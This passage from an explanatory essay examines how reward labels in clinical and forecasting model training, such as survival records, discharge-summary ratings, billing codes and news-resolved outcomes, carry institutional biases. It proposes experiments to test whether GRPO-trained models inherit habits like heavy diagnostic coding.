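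Even recorded survival depends partly on institutional decisions. Two hypothetical hospitals each treat 100 identical sepsis patients, 20 of whom will die within a month. The first keeps all 20 until they die, and its average reward is 0.60, ignoring the discount. The second sends five of them to a hospice, where they die a few days later. Its average reward is 0.70 because those five count as survivors in its records. A critic trained on both hospitals' records would assign a higher value to the second hospital's doses, as if they had saved five people. In practice, a shift towards hospice care explained part of the recorded fall in American sepsis deaths between 2009 and 2014.

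Withdrawal of care can bias the reward in the other direction. Doctors and families sometimes stop life support because they expect the patient to die or to survive with severe disabilities. The patient then dies in hospital, and her death lowers the critic's estimate of the treatment she was getting. If doctors usually withdraw life support from patients who need very high doses of vasopressors, few such patients will survive, even if some could have recovered. The critic may then overestimate the danger of high doses.

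Pei and colleagues tested the system only on past records. They estimated that the value of its choices for 500 patients in MIMIC-III was 0.214 higher than that of clinicians' choices, on a scale from −1 to +1. At a hospital in Beijing, the estimated advantage was 0.058, which could be due to chance. These estimates are fragile because few patients received exactly the treatment sequence the system recommends. One version of the system had an estimated value of 1.022, above the scale's maximum.

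Survival is also a crude measure of success. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* that it treats all survivors alike, whether they recover fully or leave hospital with failing organs. They had a language model read discharge summaries and rate each patient's course from 1 to 5. They derived a reward from these ratings and used it to train a numerical treatment model. In their evaluation, this model's choices were associated with faster recovery from shock and more days without organ support than the choices of models rewarded for survival, while mortality was about the same.

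The richer reward again gives professional judgement a larger role, because doctors write the discharge summaries. On Tan and colleagues' scale, a death after rapid or possibly preventable deterioration gets a 1, and a death after a long and largely irreversible illness gets a 2. The doctor who writes the summary may well have treated the patient, and she has legal and professional reasons to describe a death as unavoidable. Three clinicians reviewed the ratings for 150 summaries. Their review can show whether the language model rated the summaries sensibly, but not whether the doctors wrote them candidly.

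Some developers deliberately build professional norms into the reward. In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a liver cancer model using GRPO, with separate rewards for ranking treatments in line with clinical guidelines and for estimating survival. Rewarding agreement with guidelines is often reasonable, because a good guideline draws on randomised trials, whereas survival in ordinary records also depends on who was well enough to have an operation. A model that learned only from those records could mistake the good health of surgical patients for a benefit of surgery. Departing from professional norms is an advantage only where the norms are wrong and the recorded outcomes are more reliable.

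### Elections, court rulings and other public events

Forecasting offers rewards that no hospital or insurer controls. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, who work at the company Lightning Rod Labs, trained a language model on 5,120 questions about politics, business and the economy. For each question, the model saw only news published before a certain date and estimated the probability, p, that an event would happen. Once the outcome was known, it received a log score:

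reward = y·log(p) + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)

Here y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If events of a certain kind happen 30% of the time, a forecast of 30% gets the highest average reward, and an overconfident forecast gets a lower one. Training cut the model's Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, by 27% on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The trained model also did better than a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

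The paper gives election results and court decisions as examples of objective outcomes. They are objective in that the model cannot influence them and anyone can look them up. But a reward based on court decisions teaches a model to predict what judges will decide. Like the verdict-trained models, such a model suits a lawyer forecasting a case but not someone who wants to know whether the defendant committed the crime.

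The reward depended on a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which determined what had happened from later news. Turtel and colleagues argue that its errors add only noise, since it was not given the forecasts. Withholding the forecasts does prevent them from influencing the labels, but it does not make the errors random. If newspapers repeat a false statement by the police or a company, the second model will probably reproduce the error each time. The researchers also discarded questions that it could not settle with high confidence, so these labels are selective too, and the forecasting model learned from events that the press covered clearly.

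Applying the same log score to medical records would not correct for unrecorded illness. In group B at the start, 20% of people were ill but only 12% had the illness on record. A forecast of 12% would score an average of −0.367 for this group, better than the −0.389 for the true figure of 20%. The score rewards an honest forecast of the label, which here understates the rate of illness.

### Testing for inherited incentives

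Researchers have found evidence for several steps in the argument that a rewarded model will inherit the incentives behind its labels. Coding intensity in Medicare varies with how the government pays for care. Training with GRPO makes a model agree more often with the recorded codes. Changing the reward labels can substantially change what a model learns. It is reasonable to infer that a model rewarded for matching codes from an insurer that codes heavily would also code heavily. But none of the experiments described here tested this inference, and it could be wrong if nothing in the notes that the model reads reflects the extra codes.

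One result from Liao and colleagues gives an indirect hint. They tested several models on patients from the Boston hospital who had one of four abdominal diseases, such as appendicitis. Their 72-billion-parameter model was barely ahead of DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model that they had not trained on the hospital's records, at naming the main disease (0.89 against 0.88). Its lead was larger at predicting the patients' full diagnosis codes (0.35 against 0.26). Apparently, medical knowledge was enough to recognise the disease, but training on the hospital's records helped the model predict the codes. The model may have learned the hospital's billing habits, but it could equally have learned only harmless knowledge, such as the usual names for common secondary conditions.

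Researchers could test this directly by training two identical models on similar patients, one with codes from private Medicare plans and the other with codes from traditional Medicare. Both models would then code the same new notes. If the first model listed vascular disease more often, the difference would have to come from the training records. Doctors who did not know which model had produced which list could then check whether the notes supported the extra codes, since private plans also record some real illnesses that traditional Medicare misses.

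Researchers could run a cheaper version by planting a habit themselves, as Ceccon and colleagues did with simpler models. They could add a well-paid code to 60% of the files whose summaries mention leg pain, then train one model on the altered files and another on the originals. If the reward exaggerates habits, as the arithmetic suggests, GRPO should push the first model to add the code to well over 60% of new summaries that mention leg pain. Comparing that model before and after GRPO would show how much of the habit came from supervised fine-tuning and how much from the reward.

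Developers who can't wait for such tests could use Ye and colleagues' method of finding doubtful labels. A separate model would work out the codes from the notes alone, and doctors would review the cases where its codes differed most from the file. In the earlier example, this would probably restore C and remove D. It would not help a woman whose diabetes nobody had looked for, because her notes would not mention the disease either. The doctors would find that her file agreed with her notes, and the model being trained would still be rewarded for leaving diabetes out.
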